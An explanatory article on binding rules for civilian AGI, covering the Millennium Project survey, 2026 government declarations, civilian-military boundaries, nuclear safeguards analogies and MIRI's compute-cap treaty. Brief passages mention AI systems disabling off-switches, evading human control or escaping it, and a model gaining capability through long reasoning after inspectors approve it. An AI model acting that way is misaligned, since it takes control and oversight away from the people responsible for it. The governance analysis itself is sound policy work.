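# Binding rules for non-military AGI and the problems of enforcing them

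## What binding rules for non-military AGI are and where the proposals come from

Binding rules for non-military artificial general intelligence (AGI) are legal requirements on the states and companies that build, sell or use very capable AI outside the armed forces and intelligence services. Some proposals cap the computation used to train a model, and some require a licence before release. Others set standards for how a running system behaves, require developers to report accidents, or restrict the movement of chips and models across borders. No global treaty of this kind exists, but parts of one appear in national and regional laws, in draft treaties and, since September 2026, in a series of government declarations.

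A binding rule legally requires a company to do something, such as test its models, even if it no longer wants to. A company that has only promised to test can drop the promise when a competitor pulls ahead, and nobody can take it to court for doing so.

### What the terms cover

AGI has no agreed definition. Broadly, it means AI that can handle new problems across most fields at least about as well as people. In *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, also required the system to act autonomously and be able to edit its own code. If a law used this narrower definition, a developer could build a system that solves unfamiliar problems better than people, prevent it from editing its own code, and argue that the AGI rules did not apply.

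A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The researchers who introduced the term in a July 2023 white paper later gave a second condition in Lawfare, that the model could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading human control. Because the first condition is relative to current models, a model that was at the frontier two years ago no longer qualifies, even though its capabilities have not changed.

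The Millennium Project classed the generative AI of 2023 as narrow AI, and one of the institutional designs it tested put frontier models in the narrow-AI division of a UN agency, with a separate division for AGI. Governments in 2026 mostly write about frontier models. A rule for "AGI" in the 2023 sense and a rule for "frontier models" in the 2026 sense could therefore cover quite different systems, even if the duties are worded identically.

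### From a duty to a penalty

A rule has to pass through four steps before it constrains anyone. The first is a duty. In an invented example, no company may train a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) without its government's permission. The second is a declaration, in which the company tells its regulator that it will train a model on 50,000 AI chips for three weeks. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster performs 2 × 10¹⁹ a second and about 3.6 × 10²⁵ in three weeks, which is well under the limit.

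Verification means gathering evidence that does not depend on the company's word. For example, inspectors might check the data centre's electricity records. If those show the cluster at full load for two months, the run could have reached about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, and the company would need to explain the records. The last step is a consequence. Once the regulator has established a violation, it fines the company or forbids it to use the model. Inspectors need the declaration to compare with their records, and without a consequence the company could keep using the model even after the violation is established.

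A treaty binds the states that join it but does not ordinarily bind companies directly. Each state must impose the duty on its own companies through domestic law, and the state's regulator inspects and fines them. A treaty can therefore fail in two ways that a national law cannot, because a state may join but pass a weak law, or may not join at all.

The Millennium Project based its own scheme on this division of labour. National authorities would license developers, and a UN agency would certify their licensing procedures. One participant in its survey compared the arrangement to civil aviation, where each country runs its own licensing, inspections and penalties and the UN coordinates them.

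### The Millennium Project's survey

The scheme came out of a three-phase study. In the first phase, in 2023, the Project gathered the views of 55 AGI experts and thought leaders from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia on 22 questions. One question was what enforcement powers a UN convention on AGI would need. The Project interviewed some of the 55, took written answers from others, and collected the views of the rest from statements they had already made online. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for this phase.

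In the second phase, the Millennium Project turned the material into a list of possible rules and asked a wider group to rate them. Its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports the results. The survey was a Real-Time Delphi. In an ordinary Delphi survey, experts answer several questionnaires in turn, each based on the results of the one before. The real-time version has no rounds, so participants could return as often as they liked before the deadline, read what others had written and change their own answers.

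The survey ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. In that time, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. (The PDF appears to say 2,292 because a footnote mark follows the 229.) The same page says 113 people signed in but gave no answers, which is four more than those totals imply, and the Project's website gives 335 participants. These discrepancies don't change the findings, but the exact counts are uncertain.

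Six of the twelve questions were about rules. They listed 41 possible requirements for "a nonmilitary AGI governance system" and for a UN agency that would certify national licensing. Respondents scored each requirement on a scale up to 10, and the published percentages are the share who gave it a 9 or 10. The highest, 75%, was for a requirement that an AGI be unable to disable its human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention. A requirement to prove safety before certification got 57%.

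A score of 57% does not mean that 43% were opposed, since a respondent who gave an 8 counts the same as one who gave the lowest mark. Respondents also used the scale to measure different things. One liked the idea of governance software inside AGI systems but gave it a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. Another gave a 10 to monitoring for signs of superintelligence, mostly to encourage discussion of it.

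Respondents also rated how effective five models of global governance would be, on a five-point scale from "very high" to "very low" with "50/50" in the middle.

| Governance model | Very high or high | Low or very low (number of people) | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of governments, companies, academics and NGOs, using narrow AI tools to apply the rules | 51% | 35 | 179 |
| UN AGI agency, with some functions left to existing UN and trade bodies | 47% | 45 | 184 |
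| Decentralised AGI that no one owns | 45% | 46 | 187 |
| Most powerful chips held in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 64 | 180 |
| UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 49 | 190 |

Only 90 of the 179 people rated the winning model high or very high. That is 50.3%, slightly less than the published 51%, which comes from adding two rounded figures. A UN agency did barely better than a decentralised system with no owner, so the panel had not settled whether there should be a central authority. The supervised computing centres drew by far the most low ratings. Of the five models, this one would give an international body the most physical control over AI development and would require states and companies to give up the most.

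Respondents were similarly split over whether a UN body could enforce anything. Sceptics pointed out that the UN had not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons or the laying of landmines, and could not make countries keep their pledges on greenhouse gases. One added that AGI would be much harder to inspect than weapons, which inspectors can physically examine. Another expected mandatory registration to drive developers underground, and suggested giving those who volunteered for monitoring early access to the best chips. Several wanted a UN agency that would persuade and issue declarations but have no coercive powers.

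Respondents on the other side wanted mandatory rules for both public and private bodies, a UN agency in which no country held a veto, or an international court that could impose sanctions or award compensation. The Millennium Project summarised the majority view as a middle position in which some global governance is necessary but enforcement, licensing and auditing happen nationally.

The hardest case was a proposal to let the UN agency intercept chip deliveries and electricity supplies to serious repeat offenders. Of those who scored it, 38% gave it a 9 or 10. One objector said this lay outside the UN's charter and would need a large expansion of international policing powers. That seems right for the UN as it stands, although the Project's summary describes the agency as acting "in cooperation with governments", which would leave the interception to states.

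The sceptics' examples also mix two problems: states that don't join a treaty and members that break it. Landmines are largely an example of the first, since the United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty that bans them. North Korea is an example of the second, because it joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later built a bomb. Better inspectors would help only with the second problem.

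The survey's percentages describe its panel and cannot be taken as the views of AI experts, let alone of governments. The Project's own national branches and contacts recruited the panel, and people then chose whether to take part. Among those who gave their gender, 76% were men. Europeans made up 39% of the panel and Africans 3%. The participants included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, many consultants and futurists, two science fiction authors, and several of the Project's own people, among them its head, Jerome Glenn. People who thought AGI a fantasy, or the UN a waste of time, had little reason to take part, though a few did. The survey is more useful as a list of 41 candidate rules, with objections to many of them.

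According to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, asked Glenn on the basis of the study to form and chair a High-Level Expert Panel on AGI. Its members included Russell, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. They served in a personal capacity, so the panel could recommend rules but not commit governments to them. Because the panel grew out of the study and had the same chair, it was not an independent check on the study.

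### Where governments stood in late 2026

By early December 2026, several groups of governments had endorsed statements on frontier AI. None is legally binding, and neither the United States nor China had signed the two that were open for signature.

The President of Finland and the Prime Minister of Norway launched the first of them on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes three requests. Companies should adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The call outlines three of the four steps but leaves out the consequence, and it asks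 companies to write the "mandatory" testing into their own protocols.

*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the official count at launch as 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the European Commission, and listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent. Most of the companies that build frontier models have their headquarters in one of those six countries.

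France then gathered its own group, and six states signed the Paris Call on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists four civil-society organisations and ten companies. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, three large American developers whose own government had not endorsed the text. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised. The compliance commitment depends on domestic law, and it requires nothing where a national authority has not set or recognised a standard.

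The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification, transparency, incident reporting and risk management among the areas where results are urgent, but the published Canadian version omits verification.

Britain had signed neither text and wanted an agreement of its own. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on one core principle, that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of*, 2026). The compact is still only a proposal, but the United States and China both belong to the G20, which gives it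 a chance the other two texts did not have.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to secure international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. This order is awkward because an international agreement applies to companies only through such laws. The United States took a different approach. In September, President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation.

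UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the most ambitious timetable. He cannot impose a framework on member states, but at the close of a summit in Barbados on 23 November he urged them to develop a multilateral one for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). States could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

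Guterres took the appeal to the Security Council the next day and said that the companies that build these systems must be held accountable, as companies are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he requested a "legally binding instrument" for lethal autonomous weapons but a "framework" for frontier AI in general, a term that leaves open whether the rules would be legally binding. In the same speech, he warned that the line between civilian and military uses of technology was blurring.

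## Where civilian AI ends and military AI begins

A rule limited to non-military AI needs a test to decide which systems are military. Proposals and laws have used three tests, based on who builds the system, what people use it for, and whether the activity relates to defence or national security. All three classify targeting software that an army writes for itself as military and a shopping chatbot as civilian. They give different results for a general-purpose model that a company sells to both the public and the army.

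### Three tests

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues treat all AI as civilian unless someone builds it under a state's "direct authority" for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. On this definition, a tax office's model is civilian, and so is a model that a company develops on its own account and later sells to an air force. A regulator can apply the test before training starts, when nobody yet knows all the uses, by reading contracts and ownership records. But they leave "direct authority" undefined, so it is unclear whether it covers a defence ministry that owns the laboratory, pays for one training run, or only reserves the first copy. Elsewhere they base the distinction on the technology's "application context", which would make the air force's copy military.

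The European Union's AI Act separates military from civilian AI by purpose. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers any type of organisation, including private contractors. Because of the word "exclusively", drone-navigation software that a company sells only to armies is outside the Act, but the company has to comply if it also sells the software to farmers.

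Under *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the Act applies to anyone who uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, and that user must make the system comply. The recital's opening omits the word "exclusively", which Article 2(3) uses to limit the military exclusion. Article 2(3) has legal force and the preamble only guides its interpretation, so the narrower exclusion should prevail.

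The Act covers police work but not national security, so disputes over that boundary are likely. According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. For example, if officers used face recognition in a railway station to look for a suspected terrorist, the search would fit both descriptions.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, exempts AI activities according to the interest they serve. Under Article 3 of its 2024 Framework Convention on AI, matters of national defence fall outside the convention. A state also need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The article does not limit these exemptions to systems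 used exclusively for such purposes, and each state makes the first judgement about its own security interests, so this test gives governments the most discretion of the three.

### One model under each test

Suppose a European company trains a general-purpose model in its own data centre, at its own expense, and sells access to the public. Six months later it adapts a copy to plan supply convoys and analyse drone footage, and installs it on a defence ministry's servers.

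| | Builder (Trager and colleagues) | Purpose (EU AI Act) | Interest involved (Council of Europe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Civilian | Covered indirectly, through duties on the company once it sells the model | Mostly outside, as research on a system not yet available for use |
| Original weights | Civilian | Covered, because the company sells the model to the public | No separate rule for weights |
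| The public's use | Civilian | Covered | Covered, through measures that each state chooses |
| The ministry's copy and its use | Civilian if the company adapted it on its own account, unclear if the ministry directed the work | Outside while the use is exclusively military | Outside |

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from a system built on it, and the military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only systems. A company that sells a model to the public therefore keeps its duties for that model, whatever a defence ministry does with its copy. It is harder to say whether a company that supplies a model only to the ministry has the same duties, because the exclusion does not mention models.

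If the ministry signs a contract to direct the company's next training run, the run stops being civilian under the builder test when the contract takes effect, even though the engineers, the chips and the building stay the same. Any civilian cap on training or duty to declare the run then no longer applies.

The purpose test makes this kind of relabelling less practical for a company that depends on public sales. The resulting system stays outside the AI Act only while nobody sells it or uses it for anything civilian, and such a company can't accept that condition for its main product. A state that wants the capability for itself and doesn't need the revenue loses nothing by accepting it. If the company later sells a smaller model trained on the military model's outputs, the Act applies to the smaller model, but by then the more capable model already exists and the civilian regulator has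 had no chance to examine it.

### The case for starting with civilian AI

Trager and colleagues give three reasons for exempting military AI, even though a state could easily exploit the exemption. First, private companies lead the field. Trager and colleagues cite estimates that American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022 and the US government about $3 billion, whereas nuclear weapons and the internet began in state programmes. Second, working models of international civilian regulation exist, for example in aviation and shipping. Third, arms control is slow and often fails. They also want limits on military AI, but don't want to delay civilian rules until those limits are agreed.

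They also expect civilian rules to influence armed forces indirectly. Militaries buy much of their technology from civilian supply chains, so people may come to expect military systems to meet civilian safety standards. Techniques for monitoring companies could later be used in agreements between armies.

Companies still build the leading models in 2026, so the first reason holds. The second, the aviation precedent, is weaker. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the basis of international aviation rules, exempts aircraft used in military, customs and police services. This exemption does limited harm, because a badly maintained bomber mostly endangers its own crew and the people beneath it. If a military AI system escaped human control, or a thief copied its weights, it could endanger as many people as a civilian system with the same abilities. Aviation is good evidence that states will join a regime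 that exempts their armed forces, but much weaker evidence that such a regime would prevent an AI catastrophe.

One participant in The Millennium Project's survey asked how a civilian agency would control the spread of AGI among military agencies. Another saw a contradiction in licensing only non-military systems while trying to prevent an arms race. Respondents also rated seven design features for the proposed UN agency, and 66% gave a 9 or 10 to the ability to address and deter dangerous AGI arms races, the highest share for any feature. An agency confined to civilian licensing would have little power over such races. One respondent proposed a parallel military programme under the UN Security Council.

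The objection is right that a civilian agency has little power over an army. The case for civilian rules still holds while companies carry out most frontier training, because the rules then cover most of the activity that worries people. But the rules could change where training happens. If civilian projects face caps and delays that military projects don't, governments gain a reason to move the most ambitious work under military control.

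Something similar happened with nuclear testing. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection. Both countries then tested underground for more than 25 years. This partial rule was worth having because it largely ended the fallout from American and Soviet tests, but it did not stop the development of new weapons.

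### The nuclear withdrawal clause

Nuclear law has a conditional military exemption, which makes it a useful model for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs these safeguards, which consist of accounting and inspection. The treaty forbids these states nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear material. Carlson (2021) explains that this implies they can keep material outside safeguards for a non-explosive military use. The standard example is fuel for a submarine's reactor. Naval propulsion came up when the IAEA's committee negotiated the exemption clause, according to a drafting history from VCDNP (2023), a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna.

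The procedure is in paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the template for safeguards agreements under the treaty. It works as follows:

- The state informs the IAEA of the activity. It must make clear that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep this material for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make nuclear explosives from the material while safeguards are off.
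- The state and the IAEA agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
- The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.
- Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA has to agree to each arrangement, but only to its timing, procedures and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it.

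No state had used the clause when Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021 that Australia would acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Five years later, Australia and the IAEA's secretariat had still not agreed on an arrangement. China disputes the plan's legitimacy at meetings of the IAEA's board. The FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) argues for all three partners that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that the treaty permits transfers at any level of enrichment. The clause worries people because some submarine reactors run on uranium enriched enough for a bomb, so the material that leaves routine inspection can be the most dangerous a state has.

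An AI treaty could copy the procedure. A state would notify an international body that it was withdrawing AI chips for military use, report the total, and return them to civilian rules when the military work ended. Two differences would make the AI version weaker.

The more serious difference is that the NPT's ban on nuclear explosives still binds a state while its submarine fuel is outside safeguards. A treaty that capped only civilian training would have no equivalent ban, so the state could use the withdrawn chips for the same training that the treaty forbids to companies. For the parallel to hold, the treaty would need at least one prohibition that also applied to armed forces.

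The other difference is that people can copy model weights. The IAEA can keep accounts of uranium because a kilogram in a submarine cannot also be in a power station, but a ministry can hold a full copy of a model while the company goes on selling the original. Trager and colleagues note that computing hardware is "rivalrous", meaning that if one holder has it, another cannot. A withdrawal clause could therefore work with accounts of chips, but not of models.

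### Why military AI is hard to tell apart

Nuclear inspectors accepted limits on their access and could still take useful measurements. Whether the same compromise would work for AI depends partly on the technology itself. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* offers the most developed theory of how a technology's civilian and military uses affect arms control. It describes each technology by two variables.

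*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on physical characteristics, whether military and civilian versions follow different paths of development, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to catch cheating.

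*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. Inspectors who examine a highly integrated technology are likely to learn about other weapons or commercial products that the agreement doesn't cover, so a state will want to give them less access.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
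| **Few uses** | Best prospects: mature long-range missiles | Possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Possible with limited inspections or intelligence: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone": anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons, recent drones |

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a data set of 24 technologies that modern states have armed themselves with. States reached agreements on almost none of the technologies in the dead zone. Their main case is the attempt to ban anti-satellite weapons late in the Cold War. The Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which Washington regarded as civilian, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that verifying a comprehensive ban was impossible because some systems built for other missions could also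 attack satellites. It added that disclosing information through cooperative measures could create an unacceptable risk.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but it still joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those inspectors would have learned little about its tanks or aircraft.

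Vaynman and Volpe argue that military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones from the outside, with any signs of their purpose buried in code. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings. States will refuse, because inspections could expose techniques that also support many other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and conclude that controls on military AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

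That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. They study one influence on arms control while holding the others constant, and they classified the technologies themselves. Their paper also treats AI mainly as software, whereas frontier training needs large buildings full of specialised chips. Daley, a Canadian university's chief AI officer, applies the theory to these installations and finds them harder to classify. A training cluster uses a lot of power and depends on a concentrated supply chain, which makes it fairly easy to observe. But one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector who finds it won't know from that alone which of these it serves.

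Much of this uncertainty matters because of the military exemption. If a limit on training applied to everyone, an inspector would need to establish only how much computation a run used. If it applies only to civilian runs, the inspector also has to establish what the run was for and who directed it, which are the facts that are hardest to observe and that states most want to hide. Removing the exemption would simplify detection, but inspectors would then need access to military sites, which governments created the exemption largely to avoid.

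### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When the law exempts military use, the supplier's contract can still limit it. Anthropic tried to set such limits by seeking assurances that the US Department of Defense would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Courts have split over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models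 was a security risk, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company requested a rehearing.

Under the builder test, Claude is civilian even when the Pentagon runs it, because Anthropic built it as a commercial product. A civilian regulator that tried to impose conditions on the Pentagon's copy could expect at least as much resistance as Anthropic met in the dispute. The majority's reasoning also casts doubt on any safety rule that requires a developer to keep some control over a model after delivery, because a defence ministry may see that control as a vulnerability.

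This is a dispute between one government and one supplier. A state that rejects limits from a contractor might still accept them in a treaty that bound its rivals equally, as the United States did with chemical weapons. But the dispute is direct evidence that at least one leading AI power will penalise a company over restrictions the company considers basic.

### Possible repairs

The simplest remedy is to draft the military exemption narrowly. A treaty could borrow the word "exclusively" from the AI Act's military exemption, so that any project with a civilian purpose would count as civilian, whoever directs it. It could also require a declaration before training starts and make the state, not the company, claim the exemption. Relabelling a civilian project as military would then leave a record, although a state could still hide a project by not declaring it.

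A more ambitious fix is to count military computation without inspecting its content, just as the IAEA receives the total quantity of unsafeguarded uranium without learning about the submarine. Suppose a state could withdraw no more than an agreed number of chips. With the invented figures used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip and a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a military pool of 100,000 chips could reach the limit in about 29 days. A pool of 5,000 would need about 19 months. Inspectors who knew only the size of the pool could therefore calculate the largest run it could have completed by a given date, assuming the state had no hidden chips.

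Chips might eventually produce cryptographic evidence of how their owner had used them without revealing the work itself. Daley warns that a rival could combine even this limited evidence with satellite images, power consumption and hiring records to estimate when a country was developing new models or how fast it could mobilise its computing power. States would then restrict the data, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead to demands for more access. He wants monitoring systems that can separate proof of compliance from all other information, but regards it as conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

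A cap on military chips would also do little about models that companies have already trained. Running or adapting a model takes far less computation than creating one, so a ministry with 5,000 chips could still use a copy of the best commercial model. Vaynman and Volpe's proposal fits this problem better. They suggest that states facing a technology in the dead zone should regulate behaviour rather than possession. States might, for example, prohibit AI-run attacks on one another's power grids, whether a soldier or a contractor launched them and whether the model was labelled civilian or military. Other states could observe the effects without inspecting any software, but they could respond only after the damage was done.

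## Limits on training

Limits on training apply before a model exists, whereas a ban on AI-run attacks on power grids, for example, matters only once somebody has a model that could carry one out. Nobody knows exactly what an untrained model will be able to do, so the usual proposal is to monitor or cap the computation used to train it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods, has drafted a treaty along these lines. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit capabilities directly, but note that no one can confidently predict them before training. Computation is a rough substitute, since larger models and more data generally bring better performance. A developer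 can estimate it in advance, and a large training run needs thousands of expensive chips that outsiders have some chance of finding.

### Counting the computation

The standard estimate of training computation is

C = 6ND

where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numbers in the model that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic for each token. The model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

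For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and N counts only that part. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues put the real figure at about 3 × 10²⁴.

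The table compares the 70-billion-parameter model with the two main thresholds in MIRI's draft and with the EU and California thresholds given in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Size of the example run | Effect of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 10²² | 630 times the threshold | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
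| MIRI draft, prohibition | 10²⁴ | 6.3 times the threshold | The run is illegal |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 63% of the threshold | The model presumably carries systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 10²⁶ | 6.3% of the threshold | The model counts as a frontier model, which brings duties for its developer |

MIRI's treaty would forbid this model, while its developer would escape the extra duties in both Europe and California.

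### Duties and prohibitions

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses large-scale risks. Its developer must notify the European Commission and take on duties such as assessing those risks, but may argue that the model does not deserve the classification. California uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers must publish safety information and report serious accidents. Neither law limits the size of training runs.

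If a threshold for duties is too low, developers of some harmless models have to do unnecessary paperwork. If a threshold for prohibition is too low, the public loses useful models, and if it is too high, somebody may legally train a model that causes a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues consider the last error much the worst, so they chose a limit slightly below what models near the frontier needed in August 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, more than a hundred times that limit.

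The United States and China would lead MIRI's coalition and initially be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the system from day to day. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause a run that showed worrying capabilities, and could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

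Companies could keep using the models they already have. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and some were open-weight models that nobody could withdraw. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of older models. States would also have to put all but small clusters of AI chips under monitoring.

The limits in MIRI's draft would bind governments as well as companies. Unlike a purely civilian cap, they would still apply when a state moves its chips to military use. Sensitive sites could receive less intrusive inspections, but they would not be exempt.

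### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. A threshold that stays the same therefore permits more capable models each year. To estimate the speed of this drift, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale, using their results on 38 benchmarks. They then related capability to training computation:

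capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more computation, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. For frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The average value of k was 0.168. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

At that rate, the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of 36 in two years. If a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, its equal would then take about 2.8 × 10²³. A developer who stayed just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ could by then match a model that now takes 3.6 × 10²⁶.

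| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the estimate | Fall over two years | Computation to match today's 10²⁵ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 4-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues; high end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 36-fold | 2.8 × 10²³ |

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues could measure k for only three families of Meta's Llama models, and their full range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. The two older families implied 4-fold and 5-fold gains. The newest implied a 20-fold gain, but they trusted that result less, so the true rate may be somewhat below sixfold.

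Algorithmic progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that gains depend on the size of the training run. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, but the improvement could be only 20-fold for very small runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP. At the scale of 2023 models, a single design change, from older recurrent networks to the transformer, accounted for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. A regulator who lowered a threshold by the same percentage every year could therefore fall far behind after one discovery.

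The drift would undermine both of MIRI's thresholds. At a sixfold yearly gain, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take less than 10²² after about two years and seven months. Anyone could then train the kind of model the treaty now forbids without having to tell the inspectors. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, reaching that point would take a little over four years.

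A fixed threshold also comes to cover many ordinary models. Training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty notes that GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵ operations and that about 30 models had passed that level by 2025. The EU's threshold covered only the most advanced model of 2023, but it now covers models well behind the frontier. Raising it would exempt those models, but it would also exempt new models that reach dangerous capabilities with less computation.

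### What the count can miss

The formula C = 6ND estimates the computation used in the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that worked. Much of the computation at this stage goes into generating the attempts, so a law has to specify whether that computation counts towards the limit. MIRI's definition of a training run covers reinforcement learning and any other process that optimises the model's parameters.

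Training thresholds don't count the computation a model uses to answer a question. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations to reason for 100,000 tokens. That is tiny compared with training, but long reasoning can improve the answer considerably. A company could therefore get more capable behaviour from a model after an inspector had approved it, without training it further.

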